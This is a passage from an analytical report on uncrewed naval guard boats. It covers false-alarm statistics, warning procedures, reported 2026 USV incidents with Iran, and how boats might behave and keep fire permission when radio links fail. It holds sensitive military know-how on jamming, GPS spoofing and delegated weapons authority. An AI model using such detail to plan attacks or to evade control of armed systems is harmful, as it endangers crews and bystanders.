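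The software would flag about 20 of the 999 harmless boats (999 × 0.02), and would probably flag the attacker. That makes about 20 harmless boats for each real attacker. The chance that a flagged boat is an attacker is

P = dp ÷ [dp + f(1 − p)]

Here d is the detection rate (0.95), f is the false-alarm rate (0.02) and p is the share of approaching boats that are attackers (0.001). The chance that a flagged boat is an attacker is about 4.5 per cent. With Reifschneider's overall false-alarm rate of 4.9 per cent, the software would flag 49 harmless boats out of 1,000 boats, and the chance would fall to 1.9 per cent. With his rate for pleasure craft, it would flag 123, and the chance would be under 1 per cent.

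If the 1,000 boats passed in a week, 20 false alarms would mean about three a day. A guard force could inspect that many boats, but if it fired at every flagged boat instead, it would attack about three harmless crews a day.

The result depends heavily on p, the share of approaching boats that are attackers, which no sensor can measure. If one approaching boat in 20 were an attacker, as might happen during a battle, about 71 per cent of the boats flagged by software with the same error rates would be attackers. A commander's judgement of how likely an attack is therefore matters as much as the quality of the software. That judgement can be badly wrong, as it was at Aden in 2000.

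### How approaching and warning can help

A guard boat can ask another boat to do something, and the response is evidence that watching from the ship can't provide. In the Navy's 2016 trial, guard boats went to meet unknown vessels and labelled them harmless or suspicious, but Smalley does not mention any attempt to warn or block them.

A guard boat that met the Tharath farther out would have given everyone more time. The Rappahannock's sailors began their warnings at about 900 yards and fired a minute later. G. Murugan, one of the Tharath's crew, told The Hindu that the Americans had not given the fishermen time "to demonstrate our innocence". At 25 knots, a boat 2 nautical miles away needs 4 minutes 48 seconds to reach the ship. In that time, a supervisor could call out in several languages through the guard boat's loudspeaker, wait for a reaction, use lights or a flare, and study the deck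 through a camera.

The gain might have been smaller in practice. According to Central Command, the boat turned directly towards the ship only when within 1,000 metres of it. A guard boat 2 miles out might have had no reason to stop it, so a second guard boat closer to the ship would have had to respond to the turn.

If the other boat does not react, the guard boat can cross its path. Stopping or turning away delays a harmless skipper by a few minutes, and an attacker who does so has given up the attack, at least for the moment. The supervisor doesn't have to work out what the skipper intended, because a boat lying still 2 miles away cannot ram the ship.

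The supervisor still has to judge the boats that keep coming. In the earlier example of 20 harmless boats and one attacker, suppose a guard boat warns every boat the software flags and the attacker always ignores the warning. The table shows what happens if some of the harmless crews also fail to respond. These figures are also illustrative.

| Harmless crews that do not respond | Harmless boats still coming | Chance that a boat still coming is an attacker |
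|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 83% |
| 5% | 1 | 49% |
| 25% | 5 | 16% |

If only one harmless crew in 20 misses or misunderstands the warning, a boat that keeps coming is about as likely to be harmless as hostile. The flyers that officials distributed after the shooting may therefore have been as useful as a better camera. They made fishermen more likely to recognise a laser or a flare as an order to turn away, so a boat's failure to turn away became stronger evidence of hostile intent.

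### When the guard boat causes the behaviour

A skipper who swerves around a guard boat and speeds up may only be trying to avoid it, though the move can look hostile. Muniraj told Reuters that the Tharath's crew sped up to get around the Rappahannock because they wanted to avoid it. A fisherman might do the same when an unfamiliar, uncrewed boat comes at him at 30 knots. He may take it for a pirate, a smuggler or an attack boat, and run for his home port even if that takes him toward the protected ship.

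If a fisherman fled from a guard boat towards the warship, the boat's software would record a vessel that accelerated towards the ship after a warning. If the software then sent a second guard boat, he would have two boats chasing him and more reason to flee. Each of his reactions would look like stronger evidence of an attack, although the guard boats had caused it.

The direction from which a guard boat approaches also matters. Under the international rules for preventing collisions, a motorboat should normally give way to another crossing from its right, usually by turning right. If the protected ship is on that side, a skipper who follows the rules will turn towards it. A guard boat should therefore approach from a side that leaves the other boat an easy route away from the ship, and slow down before it gets close. It should also give more room to a boat towing nets, which can't turn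 or stop quickly.

Guard boats would provoke fewer mistakes if they approached fewer boats. Suppose one in 20 harmless skippers bolts when a guard boat approaches. If the guard boats approach all 999 harmless boats in the example, about 50 will bolt. If they approach only the 20 that the software has flagged, about one will. The software may therefore be most useful for reducing the number of harmless boats that guard boats approach.

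A supervisor who sees only the last thirty seconds of an encounter could easily blame the wrong boat. The display should show how fast the guard boat approached before the other craft sped up, from which side, and what warnings it gave in which language. Before arming any boats, navies could also send unarmed ones to meet ordinary traffic and record how often harmless crews swerve, speed up or fail to respond. This would replace the guesses in the last table with measurements from the waters where the boats will work.

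## Uncrewed boats in the Iran war of 2026

American forces had sailed unarmed USVs among the Gulf's ordinary traffic for several years before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, American forces used USVs to rescue two soldiers and to attack a naval base. They also killed people in two small Iranian boats to stop them from taking a USV. Most information about these events comes from CENTCOM, and Iranian officials dispute some of it.

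### Task Force 59 and the seizures of 2022

The Navy's Bahrain-based 5th Fleet set up Task Force 59 in 2021 to bring uncrewed vehicles and artificial intelligence into its operations in the Middle East. At first, the task force mainly did surveillance. In a 2022 exercise, according to Military Times, its vessels identified training targets and sent the information to command centres ashore. That year it also began testing the Saildrone Explorer, a wind-powered surveillance boat, in the Gulf (Naval Today, *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports*, 2026).

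In January 2024 the Navy added a unit, Task Group 59.1, to use the boats in operations. According to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026), the unit's sailors launched a handful of them from Aqaba in Jordan to observe the "pattern of life" in the Red Sea, meaning what vessels there normally do.

Iran tested how the United States would react to losing these boats. In late August 2022, a Revolutionary Guard ship towed a Saildrone Explorer in the Gulf and released it after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A few days later, an Iranian navy ship picked up two more in the Red Sea and returned them the next day. Nobody fired in either case, and Iran said the boats had been a danger to shipping.

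Task Force 59 began using the Corsair in the region in late March 2026, a month into the war. The Corsair, a 24-foot USV built by Saronic, has a top speed of 35 knots and can carry 1,000 pounds of cargo or explosives. The Navy used it mainly to watch the Iranian coast, according to *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool* (Walsh, 2026).

### The rescue off Oman

An American Apache attack helicopter with two soldiers aboard went down off Oman at about 7:30 p.m. Washington time on 8 June (3:30 a.m. on 9 June in Oman), according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026). A Corsair reached the soldiers roughly two hours later and carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter crew hoisted them up.

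Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, told The Wall Street Journal that commanders chose the Corsair because it was close and capable of the job, according to DroneXL (2026). The boat may not have been very close, since at 35 knots it could cover 70 nautical miles in two hours, but nobody has said when it set off. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Walsh that sending the boat was faster than waiting for a rescue helicopter to find the soldiers, and that the boat got them to a safer place for the pickup.

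Task Force 59 operated the boat, but the Navy has not disclosed how much it did by itself. Hawkins credited it with locating the soldiers, which could mean that its own sensors found them or that somebody sent it to a radio beacon. The Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). An operator probably watched at least the last few metres of the approach, because a boat can easily injure people in the water.

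The cause of the crash is uncertain. President Trump said that Iran had shot the helicopter down, but Iran had not claimed responsibility when WRTV published *Iran is accused of downing a US Apache*. Kelly Campa of the Institute for the Study of War told Military Times that it would be "highly unusual" for a Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, to hit a helicopter, since Shaheds typically fly to coordinates set before launch. Forces News reports that American forces nevertheless struck Iranian air defences, control stations and radar sites in response.

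### The strike on Bandar Abbas

A ceasefire began on 8 April, but Trump declared it over in July after reported attacks on tankers. On 12 July, three Corsairs carrying explosives hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) calls the strike "the first time American forces have employed sea drones in combat operations".

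CENTCOM published an aerial video that shows three boats speeding towards a raised dock and exploding, with what appeared to be a large fire after the last blast, according to CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time*. The dock seems to have been holding a miniature submarine, one of 20 in Iran's navy. The Maritime Executive notes that the video ends without any assessment of the damage.

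CENTCOM said the strikes had "degraded Iran's ability to continue attacking commercial shipping". That may be true of the whole operation, but it is impossible to tell how much the boats contributed, because American aircraft, ships and aerial drones hit dozens of other targets the same day, including coastal radars and small boats, according to CENTCOM (2026). *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes* (Schogol, 2026) reports that the recent attacks hit more than 300 targets.

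The command has not named the unit that controlled the three boats. Task Force 59 is the obvious candidate, but CENTCOM also has its own squadron for one-way attack drones, Task Force Scorpion Strike, which it set up in December 2025. In August, CENTCOM announced a multinational successor, Task Force Falcon Strike, which will attack from the air, the surface and underwater.

It is also unclear whether operators steered the three boats all the way or whether the boats coordinated with one another. The boats did not need much autonomy because their target, a dock, could not move. People could have chosen it from photographs days before and given each boat its coordinates. Five days later, the Navy relied on operators ashore for its GARC strike on the former USS Peleliu.

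### A captured vehicle and a disputed hit

On 8 September Iran captured an American Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle made by the defence company Anduril. Hawkins confirmed that the United States no longer had it. He said it was an older model that had malfunctioned while surveying the region's waters, and that it had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar.

The Dive-LD had no crew to repair it, hide it or sink it when it broke down. CENTCOM has not said what failed, whether anyone was in contact with the vehicle at the time, or whether it had instructions for a breakdown.

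*US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute expected Iran to use the capture for propaganda and to improve its own designs. The second use is realistic. Eric Lob, a political scientist at Florida International University, told Newsweek in *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* that Iran had copied or modified American and Israeli aerial drones it had brought down. Even an old vehicle without classified sensors can contain useful motors, batteries and software.

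Two days after the capture, the Revolutionary Guard said it had hit a Saildrone with hull number 5838 at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. It did not say how, or what state the boat was in. A video circulating at the time appeared to show a Saildrone in flames. An American official told Military Times that all the Saildrones were "accounted for and fully operational". The two statements cannot both be true if the hull number is right. A picture of number 5838 afloat, dated after the reported strike, would settle the matter.

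The Guard also claimed that the United States had sent uncrewed vessels into the strait to avoid a direct confrontation. Four days later, a deadly clash centred on one of those vessels.

### Two boats near Larak Island

On the night of 14 September, American forces destroyed two small boats near Larak Island, off Iran's southern coast. Hawkins said Iranian boats had "attempted to take possession" of a US surface drone. AP's *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* identifies the drone as a Saildrone.

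An unnamed American official gave Axios a fuller account, which The Tribune relays in *US destroys two Iranian boats after bid to seize drone near Hormuz*. The official said that members of the Revolutionary Guard were using the boats to hijack the Saildrone, and that an American aerial drone fired two missiles at the boats and killed most of the people aboard.

Iranian officials described the same boats as fishing vessels. Ahmad Nafisi, a deputy governor of Hormozgan province, blamed the United States and said rescuers were searching for missing fishermen. Xinhua's *2 fishing boats targeted in drone attack off Iran's southern coast* (2026) carried his account from the Iranian news agency Mehr. Tehran Times' *US drone strike targets Iranian fishing boats in the Persian Gulf* adds that the boats were unarmed and about 12 nautical miles off Larak, in waters where fishermen normally work, but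 does not mention a Saildrone.

The two versions agree on the number of boats, the night and roughly the place, but differ on who was aboard, and neither side has offered evidence that an outsider could check. Hawkins, speaking on the record, referred only to "Iranian small boats"; the unnamed official said they belonged to the Guard. Iran's officials have an equally strong interest in saying that the dead were fishermen, and the Guard keeps many of its boats among civilian vessels.

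Taking hold of a drone is more specific behaviour than steering towards a ship, as the fishermen on the Tharath did in 2012, but it can still have an innocent explanation. A fisherman might tow away an unfamiliar craft near his nets because it is in his way, or because he hopes to sell it. Saildrones can carry cameras, so this one may have filmed the men at close range. If it did, the United States could release the footage.

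Hawkins said that the Saildrone "remains under U.S. operational control", which establishes who had it afterwards but not what it did during the incident. It may have raised the alarm, or the crew of another aircraft or ship may have noticed the boats. The missiles came from a different vehicle, and the accounts do not include who approved them, what that person could see, or whether anybody warned the boats first.

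### Who escorts the ships

An American official told Axios that by September Navy ships were leading tankers through the strait in daylight as well as at night, and that about 40 merchant ships a day were getting through (summarised by Berman in *US sank two IRGC boats trying to snatch Navy drone*). By the end of November, more than 4,000 merchant ships had passed under American protection, according to CENTCOM figures in Schuler (2026), *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*.

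None of these accounts mentions guard boats. As far as the public record shows, crewed ships do the escorting, and uncrewed vehicles have other jobs. One of those jobs, mine clearance, did protect shipping. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, said that underwater drones had cleared mines from the strait without exposing minehunting crews to Iranian attack, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The nearest thing to an uncrewed escort is the deployment that article covers, in which the Seahawk, a medium-sized USV, sailed with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt in October, but in the Pacific. The Navy did not disclose what equipment the Seahawk carried.

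The Corsair's use for surveillance, one rescue and one attack on a dock provides no evidence that a group of Corsairs could keep station around a tanker, sort through the traffic ahead and stop a fast boat. Its design still suggests it could be suitable for escort, since it is much faster than a loaded tanker and Saronic built it for missions that include protecting other forces.

Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy, warned against drawing broad conclusions even about the jobs the boats have done. He told Military Times that the public examples were "an iterative learning moment, not a fully formed vision of the future fight". He thinks uncrewed systems remain particularly well suited to surveillance, and sees too little evidence so far of a meaningful change in how navies use USVs for strikes. He also pointed out that to arrive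 quickly, rescue boats would have to be waiting all over a region, which does not yet seem to be the case. The soldiers off Oman may have been lucky that a Corsair was near enough.

Tallis still called the war an "unrivaled opportunity" for the Navy to learn how to command and maintain robotic systems. The Navy knows much more than it has published, including how often the boats broke down.

### Killing people to protect an empty boat

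The moral case for firing near Larak depends mostly on who was in the boats. If the people aboard were members of the Guard, the United States was already fighting their force, and had attacked its boats many times when there was no drone to protect. If they were fishermen, protecting a Saildrone could not justify killing them. This report discusses the law on both points later.

The US military has long maintained that Saildrones use commercially available technology that is not sensitive, which weakens the argument that the boat was worth protecting. If that is true of this one, Iran would have gained little from it except something to display.

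The argument from deterrence is better. If Iranian crews could pick up Saildrones without risk, they would probably collect all of them, and the United States would lose its watch on a strait where its sailors and merchant crews are under attack. That is a reason to respond to a seizure, but not necessarily to fire missiles at once. In 2022 an American ship and helicopter recovered a Saildrone by going to it and staying there. That was in peacetime, and in September 2026 a crewed ship or helicopter so close to Larak would have been a target itself. But an aerial drone would not have put anyone at risk, and it might have been able to fire a warning shot first.

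A commander has some choices that don't involve shooting at people:

- Move the boat away. A Corsair could outrun most fishing boats. A Saildrone under sail usually could not, and neither could any boat with a dead engine.
- Make the contents useless, by erasing the software and data before anybody gets aboard. The other side still gets the hull.
- Sink the boat before the other crew reaches it. This costs the whole boat, and it becomes impossible without killing people once they are alongside.

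The commander would have to prepare for the last two, and both need either a working radio link or instructions the boat can carry out without one.

Guard boats would make such encounters more common and the decision harder. A navy that loses a surveillance boat loses information and money, but losing a guard boat can leave a gap in front of a crewed ship. A captain might reasonably use more force to prevent that gap than to save the boat itself. The captain should be able to explain how losing the boat would endanger the ship, because two men with a tow rope might be a serious threat in one place and a nuisance in another.

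Force is easier to justify when the other boat is also uncrewed. In late November American forces destroyed an Iranian USV that, according to CENTCOM, was trying to lay mines in the strait. They had watched the Guard launch it, and an aircraft hit it before it laid any (Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines* dates the strike to 28 November, Schuler to the 29th). They destroyed another on 3 December. If CENTCOM is right that both vessels were uncrewed, nobody died. Watching the launch probably helped American forces to be sure that nobody was aboard, but a guard boat that meets an unknown craft at sea has no record of its launch.

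### What loss is acceptable

Tallis cited open-source estimates that a Corsair costs about $1.1 million. He said that many uncrewed systems are cheaper than crewed ones but "not, per se, cheap". The Navy's 2026 Fighting Instructions, its guidance on how the fleet should fight, call for USVs that are easy to replace and "attritable", meaning that the Navy can accept losing some of them. The instructions do not specify how many losses are acceptable. According to Tallis, it is still unclear how to tell when a system has done enough to justify its loss.

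At that price, the three boats used at Bandar Abbas cost about $3.3 million, not counting the explosives. Saronic announced a $392 million production contract with the Navy in December 2025, which reportedly focused on the Corsair. If the Navy spent all of it on boats at $1.1 million each, it could buy about 356.

Guard duty would use up boats gradually. The table shows the average losses over 30 days at different levels of danger, assuming a navy keeps six Corsairs around ships in the strait and replaces each loss at once. The chances of loss are illustrative because nobody has published real ones.

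| Chance of losing each boat per day | Boats lost in 30 days | Cost of replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9 | $1.0 million |
| 2% | 3.6 | $4.0 million |
| 5% | 9 | $9.9 million |

A navy at war could pay any of these sums. It would have more trouble getting nine replacement boats to the Gulf and preparing them every month for a single group of six.

Michael Connell, also of the Center for Naval Analyses, told Newsweek that Iran's own drones are relatively inexpensive, while dealing with them is "costly and resource-intensive". The $1.1 million cost of a Corsair that destroys itself against a cheap skiff is more fairly compared with the damage the skiff would have done than with the price of the skiff. If a hit on a tanker would cost $100 million, leaving aside the lives of its crew, sacrificing a Corsair is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a hit by more than 1.1 percentage points.

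That calculation holds only if the skiff is probably an attacker. In the earlier example, software flagged about 20 harmless boats along with one real attacker. Sending a Corsair with a warhead at each of them would cost about $23 million and, more importantly, kill people on up to 20 harmless boats.

The acceptable loss can also change during a mission. The Corsair's operators could reasonably have risked the $1.1 million boat under fire on its way to the soldiers off Oman, but it had two people aboard on the way back. An Iranian crew would have had no obvious way of knowing that, and the operators would have had to give new instructions to any program set to treat the boat as replaceable.

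## Supervising boats when the radio link fails

On 14 October 2026 Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced that a large uncrewed vessel had for the first time deployed with an aircraft carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt, and its escorts. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises a difficulty in its title. A mothership is the crewed ship from which people control uncrewed ones. If it sinks or loses its aerials, the uncrewed vessels are still at sea with their engines running.

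The Navy did not name the vessel, but a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it was the Seahawk, a 145-ton USV 42 metres long, built by the American contractor Leidos, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). Bloomberg reports that the group left San Diego for the Middle East in late September, while The Maritime Executive gives 8 October. Leidos had announced the deployment on 8 September, according to OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026), perhaps because it counted the training beforehand as part of the deployment.

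There is no public evidence that the Seahawk has guns, although Cao asked his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Leidos delivered it unarmed in 2021, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. It is also much larger than a guard boat, and nobody has said that it screens the carrier. It is relevant here because it has to work for months within a moving group of warships, and the people supervising it may not always be able to reach it.

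ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports Leidos's claims that operators can keep control through other communications paths if the main one fails, and that in tests the vessel reached its waypoints without GPS. A second path helps if a radio breaks or a jammer covers only one frequency band, but not if every path leads to the same ship and that ship is gone.

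### Who would take over

The Navy has not settled who commands its robotic vessels, even in normal operation. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, told reporters in February 2026 that the submarine force has the underwater vehicles, the surface force has the USVs and the aviation force has the aerial drones. He thought this was a poor arrangement because one type of vehicle can rarely carry out a whole mission.

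Caudle's preferred solution is a single commander for robotic and autonomous systems. Australian Naval Institute's *Managing the US robotic fleet* (2026), relaying a USNI News report, quotes him describing "almost a joint task force commander just for these systems alone". According to Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026), he could see the post starting on a carrier group's staff, beside the officers who already run strikes, air defence, sea combat and information warfare. He also said "we're not there yet", and told DefenseScoop that the idea was about two weeks old (*Navy exploring options to solve its 'unmanned dilemma'*, 2026).

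Such an officer would give the vessels one commander instead of three. But a carrier group's staff normally sails aboard the carrier, so the officer could be lost along with the ship. Defense Daily's *Caudle* reports that the admiral hinted at another possibility, using the Navy's new frigate as a control ship for robotic systems. This would move supervisors closer to their vessels but also give an enemy a good reason to attack the frigate first.

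Caudle's Fighting Instructions, which he released on 9 February, come closest to a general policy on acting without orders. They use the term Delegated Autonomy Levels for what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do without waiting for higher command. Press accounts of his briefing the next day do not list the levels, explain what each one permits, or mention whether any covers weapons. Until the Navy publishes more, outsiders cannot assume that the levels permit an uncrewed boat to fire.

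Applying one scale to crewed and uncrewed units has a drawback. A destroyer captain who loses contact with the admiral can still notice that the situation has changed and decide not to use the freedom the orders allow, whereas an uncrewed boat with the same freedom will hold back only in the cases its programmers wrote into its software.

Navies also have an older way of working with few messages, often called command by veto. An officer reports what he is about to do and goes ahead unless the commander forbids it. This works well inside a ship, where the commander's silence means consent. Over a jammed link, silence could equally mean that the report never arrived or that the commander's refusal never reached the boat. A guard boat should therefore never treat silence as approval to fire.

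### How a supervisor loses contact

A jammer drowns a radio signal in noise, and it works best close to the receiver. Suppose a guard boat is 2 nautical miles from its ship, and an attacker with an equally powerful transmitter is 1 nautical mile from the guard boat. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the noise reaches the guard boat four times as strongly as the supervisor's orders. From half a mile away, the noise is 16 times as strong. Directional aerials and radios that hop between frequencies can overcome much of this, but the link still tends to get worse as the attacker approaches, which is when the supervisor needs it most.

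The radio link can also fail in only one direction. If a jammer is near the guard boat, the boat may stop receiving orders while its camera pictures still reach the ship. The supervisor would then be able to watch an encounter but not stop it.

The best-known loss of contact in the Black Sea happened without jamming. In September 2022, Ukrainian explosive boats on their way to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their satellite connection and washed ashore, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk. Isaacson later clarified that Musk's company SpaceX had not switched on its Starlink service around Crimea, and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to do so. Whatever the cause, the boats had no supervisor and, it seems, no useful instructions for that situation.

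Ukraine's later designs suggest that its engineers expected more trouble of this kind. The Magura V5's published specification lists a satellite link and a radio network that relays signals through an aircraft. The boat can navigate by satellite, inertial sensors and camera. Maguras still reached and sank several Russian ships, so jamming did not reliably stop them. The number it did stop is not publicly known, because a boat that disappears at night leaves little evidence of why.

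False satellite positions in the Black Sea are better documented, because they affected merchant ships. In June 2017 the master of a ship off the Russian port of Novorossiysk found that his GPS receiver put him at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. At least 20 ships nearby had the same problem. In *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), the research organisation C4ADS counted 9,883 suspected cases in Russia, Crimea and Syria over about three years, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels.

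A boat that loses GPS can switch to its other sensors, as Leidos says the Seahawk did. A plausible false signal can be worse than no signal, because the boat may have no reason to switch and would then report the wrong position to its supervisor. The boat could detect a large error by comparing its GPS position with radar distances to the protected ship or a charted headland. A test without GPS does not show that a boat can detect a false signal.

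Distance adds another weakness. Radio that travels in a straight line reaches only slightly beyond the visible horizon:

d ≈ 2.2 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the range in nautical miles, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two aerials in metres. With an aerial 25 metres up on the ship and one 2 metres up on a guard boat, the range is about 14 nautical miles. Between two guard boats it is about 6 nautical miles. A supervisor farther away needs a satellite or a relay aircraft, and an enemy can attack either.

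Caudle has said bluntly that operations in the Black Sea are a poor guide to the open ocean. At an event recorded in CSIS's *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026), he called sending a boat from one shore to another there "pretty easy" compared with his own task. In Venice in October, he spoke of crossing 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, about 30 times the roughly 300 kilometres between Odesa and Sevastopol. Boats operating that far from home depend on a nearby mothership for fuel and repairs, and probably for supervision too.

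Finally, a ship's crew may cut the link on purpose. An enemy can find a ship by taking bearings on its transmissions, so warships sometimes stop transmitting. Guard boats make this harder because they have to report to somebody. Six of them transmitting from a ring 2 miles across would reveal the ship's position at the centre, even if the ship sent nothing. During the Salaknib exercise in June 2026, the boats sent information ashore in near real time, according to the Department of War's *USV Swarm Demonstrates Maritime Security Capabilities During Exercise Salaknib 26* (2026). In a war, an enemy might have found those transmissions as useful as the commander did.

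The crew can at least notify the boats before a planned silence. If the boats have been notified that the ship will not transmit for the next 40 minutes, they need not treat the silence as an emergency. They can also keep listening, so the supervisor can break the silence with one short order.

### What a boat might do on its own

Before a boat leaves, someone has to choose what it will do if the radio link fails. The table compares five choices for a guard boat in a busy harbour, where its ship is at anchor, and in a battle at sea, where its ship is under way.

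| Lost-link behaviour | In a harbour | In battle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Usually safe, but the boat may drift into a channel | The ship leaves the boat behind |
| Return | Works if the boat has a fixed berth and a clear route | The ship has moved, and its crew may mistake the boat for an attacker |
| Hold position | Keeps the ring in place around the anchored ship | Fails unless the boat holds its position relative to the moving ship |
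| Continue escorting without firing | Useful, but nobody can stop a bad manoeuvre | Keeps watching and blocking, but may not stop a determined attacker |
| Continue under fire authority given in advance | Very dangerous, with harmless traffic and people ashore in range | May stop an attacker, but nobody can withdraw the permission |

Stopping when the radio link fails, as the Navy's CARACaS boats did in 2014, suits a test range but not escorting a moving ship. If the ship continues at 15 knots for 20 minutes while its guard boat is stopped, the ship gets 5 nautical miles ahead. A guard boat with a top speed of 22 knots would then need about 43 minutes to catch up.

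A boat that returns to its ship when the radio link fails has to find the ship first. After ten minutes without contact, a ship travelling at 15 knots could be anywhere within 2.5 nautical miles of its last known position. If the boat does find it, the sailors on deck will see a small craft heading straight at them, fast, and not answering the radio, as they would at the start of an attack. A returning boat therefore needs an agreed approach route, a low speed and a signal that works without radio, such as a coded flashing light.

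If the ship is under way, the best default is probably for the boats to keep escorting it without firing. They can follow it with their own radar, keep their spacing, and use loudspeakers and lights on any craft that comes close. They may still be able to communicate with one another, because neighbouring boats in the ring are closer to each other than to a distant supervisor. If so, they could keep dividing up the work as the Charles River boats did, but without their ship's broadcasts they would need to find intruders themselves.

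Even this default must rule out more than gunfire, because a one-way attack boat that keeps following a "block" order could hit the other craft and explode. Its warhead should become safe when the link fails, unless someone has deliberately decided otherwise.

These behaviours also differ in how predictable they are. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) distinguishes automated systems, which follow rigid rules, from autonomous ones, which can work out several courses of action and choose one. A boat that stops when it loses contact follows a rigid rule, so its supervisor knows what it is doing, but a boat that continues escorting keeps choosing its actions, and the supervisor can only estimate where it will be when the link returns.

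How long the link must be silent before a boat reacts also matters. Waves and spray often interrupt radio links for a second or two, so a boat that stopped at every gap would be useless. But at 22 knots, a boat that waited a full minute would travel 680 metres before reacting. Different functions should therefore have different delays. Permission to fire could lapse after two seconds, for example, while the boat could keep its place in the ring for several minutes before heading for a meeting point. The exact delays would have to come from trials.

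### Fire authority given in advance

The last row of the table is the contentious one. A commander who expects to lose the link could approve some use of weapons beforehand, within limits. The next section covers whether the law allows this. The practical problem is writing limits that a boat can still apply correctly when no operator can clarify them.

An order might allow a boat to fire only on a craft the supervisor has already marked, only within 1 nautical mile of the ship, for the next ten minutes, and with no more than 20 rounds. The Pentagon is paying for software that would accept orders in roughly this form. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a $100 million prize for a program that turns spoken or written instructions into tasks for many vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group, wanted people to be able to state "desired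 effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". That would make orders quicker to give, but an order such as "keep fast boats away until we are back" leaves out most of the necessary details, including what speed counts as fast. Before the boat left, the software would have to show the supervisor exactly how it had interpreted the order and point out any contradictory instructions.

If the area in which a boat may fire is drawn on a chart, an enemy can shift it by feeding the boat a false position. If the boat believes it is 2 miles west of its true position, the area shifts 2 miles east. A limit measured by radar from the protected ship is harder to falsify, and it moves with the ship. This limit has to exclude directions as well as distances, because a bullet that misses can travel several miles past its target.

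**Time.** The permission should expire automatically, since an order to end it may not get through. The boat should use its own clock to measure the time since it received the permission, because many systems get the time from satellite navigation, which may also fail.

The narrowest limit on targets is a single craft that the supervisor examined and marked before losing contact. The guard boat must keep that craft in view throughout. If the craft passes behind a ferry and something similar comes out on the other side, the permission should end. "Hostile boats" is not a usable limit because harmless boats can look like attackers, as the fishermen off Jebel Ali did. "Boats without anyone aboard" is better in principle, but a guard boat's camera cannot see inside a wheelhouse.

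Boats that cannot communicate cannot keep a shared count of shots fired. If the commander allows 60 rounds for a group of six, each boat needs its own allowance of 10 before the links fail. Otherwise each could fire all 60, for a total of 360.

The limits on area and time do most to protect bystanders. If the boat may fire on any craft that its software flags, the expected number of harmless craft it attacks is roughly

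N = r × t × f

where r is the number of harmless craft entering the area per hour, t is the duration of the permission in hours and f is the share of harmless craft that the software wrongly flags. The table uses the 2 per cent false-alarm rate from the earlier example, with invented traffic.

| Setting | Harmless craft per hour | Permission lasts | Harmless craft attacked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
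| Open water | 6 | 10 minutes | 0.02 |
| Open water | 6 | 6 hours | 0.72 |
| Busy harbour approach | 60 | 10 minutes | 0.2 |
| Busy harbour approach | 60 | 6 hours | 7.2 |

A commander might accept the risk in the first row during a battle in which boats have already attacked the ship, but probably no one would accept the risk in the last row. The calculation also assumes that harmless crews behave normally, but some would swerve or speed up when a guard boat approached.

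No limit on the permission removes a further objection, which is that the commander grants it based on the situation at the time, and a ceasefire, a surrender or a lifeboat in the water can change that situation within minutes. Supporters of advance authority can reply that a missile crew accepts the same risk each time it fires at a distant ship. That reply is somewhat persuasive when the permission lasts only as long as a missile's flight, but much less so when it lasts all afternoon.

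### Passing the boats to another supervisor

If the mothership is lost, somebody on another ship could take over, but only if the Navy arranged it beforehand. The boats would need a list of who may supervise them and in what order, and a way to check that whoever is sending commands is on the list, such as cryptographic keys. Each boat should have its own keys, so that an enemy who captures one boat, as Iran captured an American underwater vehicle in September 2026, cannot command the rest.

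One workable method is to make control expire unless it is renewed. The supervisor's console renews its control of each boat every few seconds. If a boat receives no renewal for, say, a minute, it accepts the next person on the list as its supervisor. This handover requires no action from the first ship, so it works even if everyone aboard is dead.

A partial failure is harder to handle. Suppose jamming cuts three of the six boats off from the first supervisor. Those three would switch to the second supervisor, and two people would be running one ring of boats. Both might send a boat to the same intruder, or each might leave it to the other. If the boats can still communicate with each other, they could follow a rule that they switch supervisors only when a majority, at least four, have lost contact with the first. In a three-three split, none would switch, and the three without a supervisor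 would escort without firing.

The new supervisor also starts with little idea of what has happened. A craft lying still 300 metres from a guard boat could belong to a fisherman who obeyed a warning five minutes ago or to an attacker waiting for a chance. Each boat should therefore report the craft around it, the warnings it has given, its fuel and ammunition, and any permission to fire still in force. That permission should not carry over, because a different person is now responsible for the shot. The new supervisor should check the situation and approve again, even though an attacker can use the delay.

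### Reconstructing what happened

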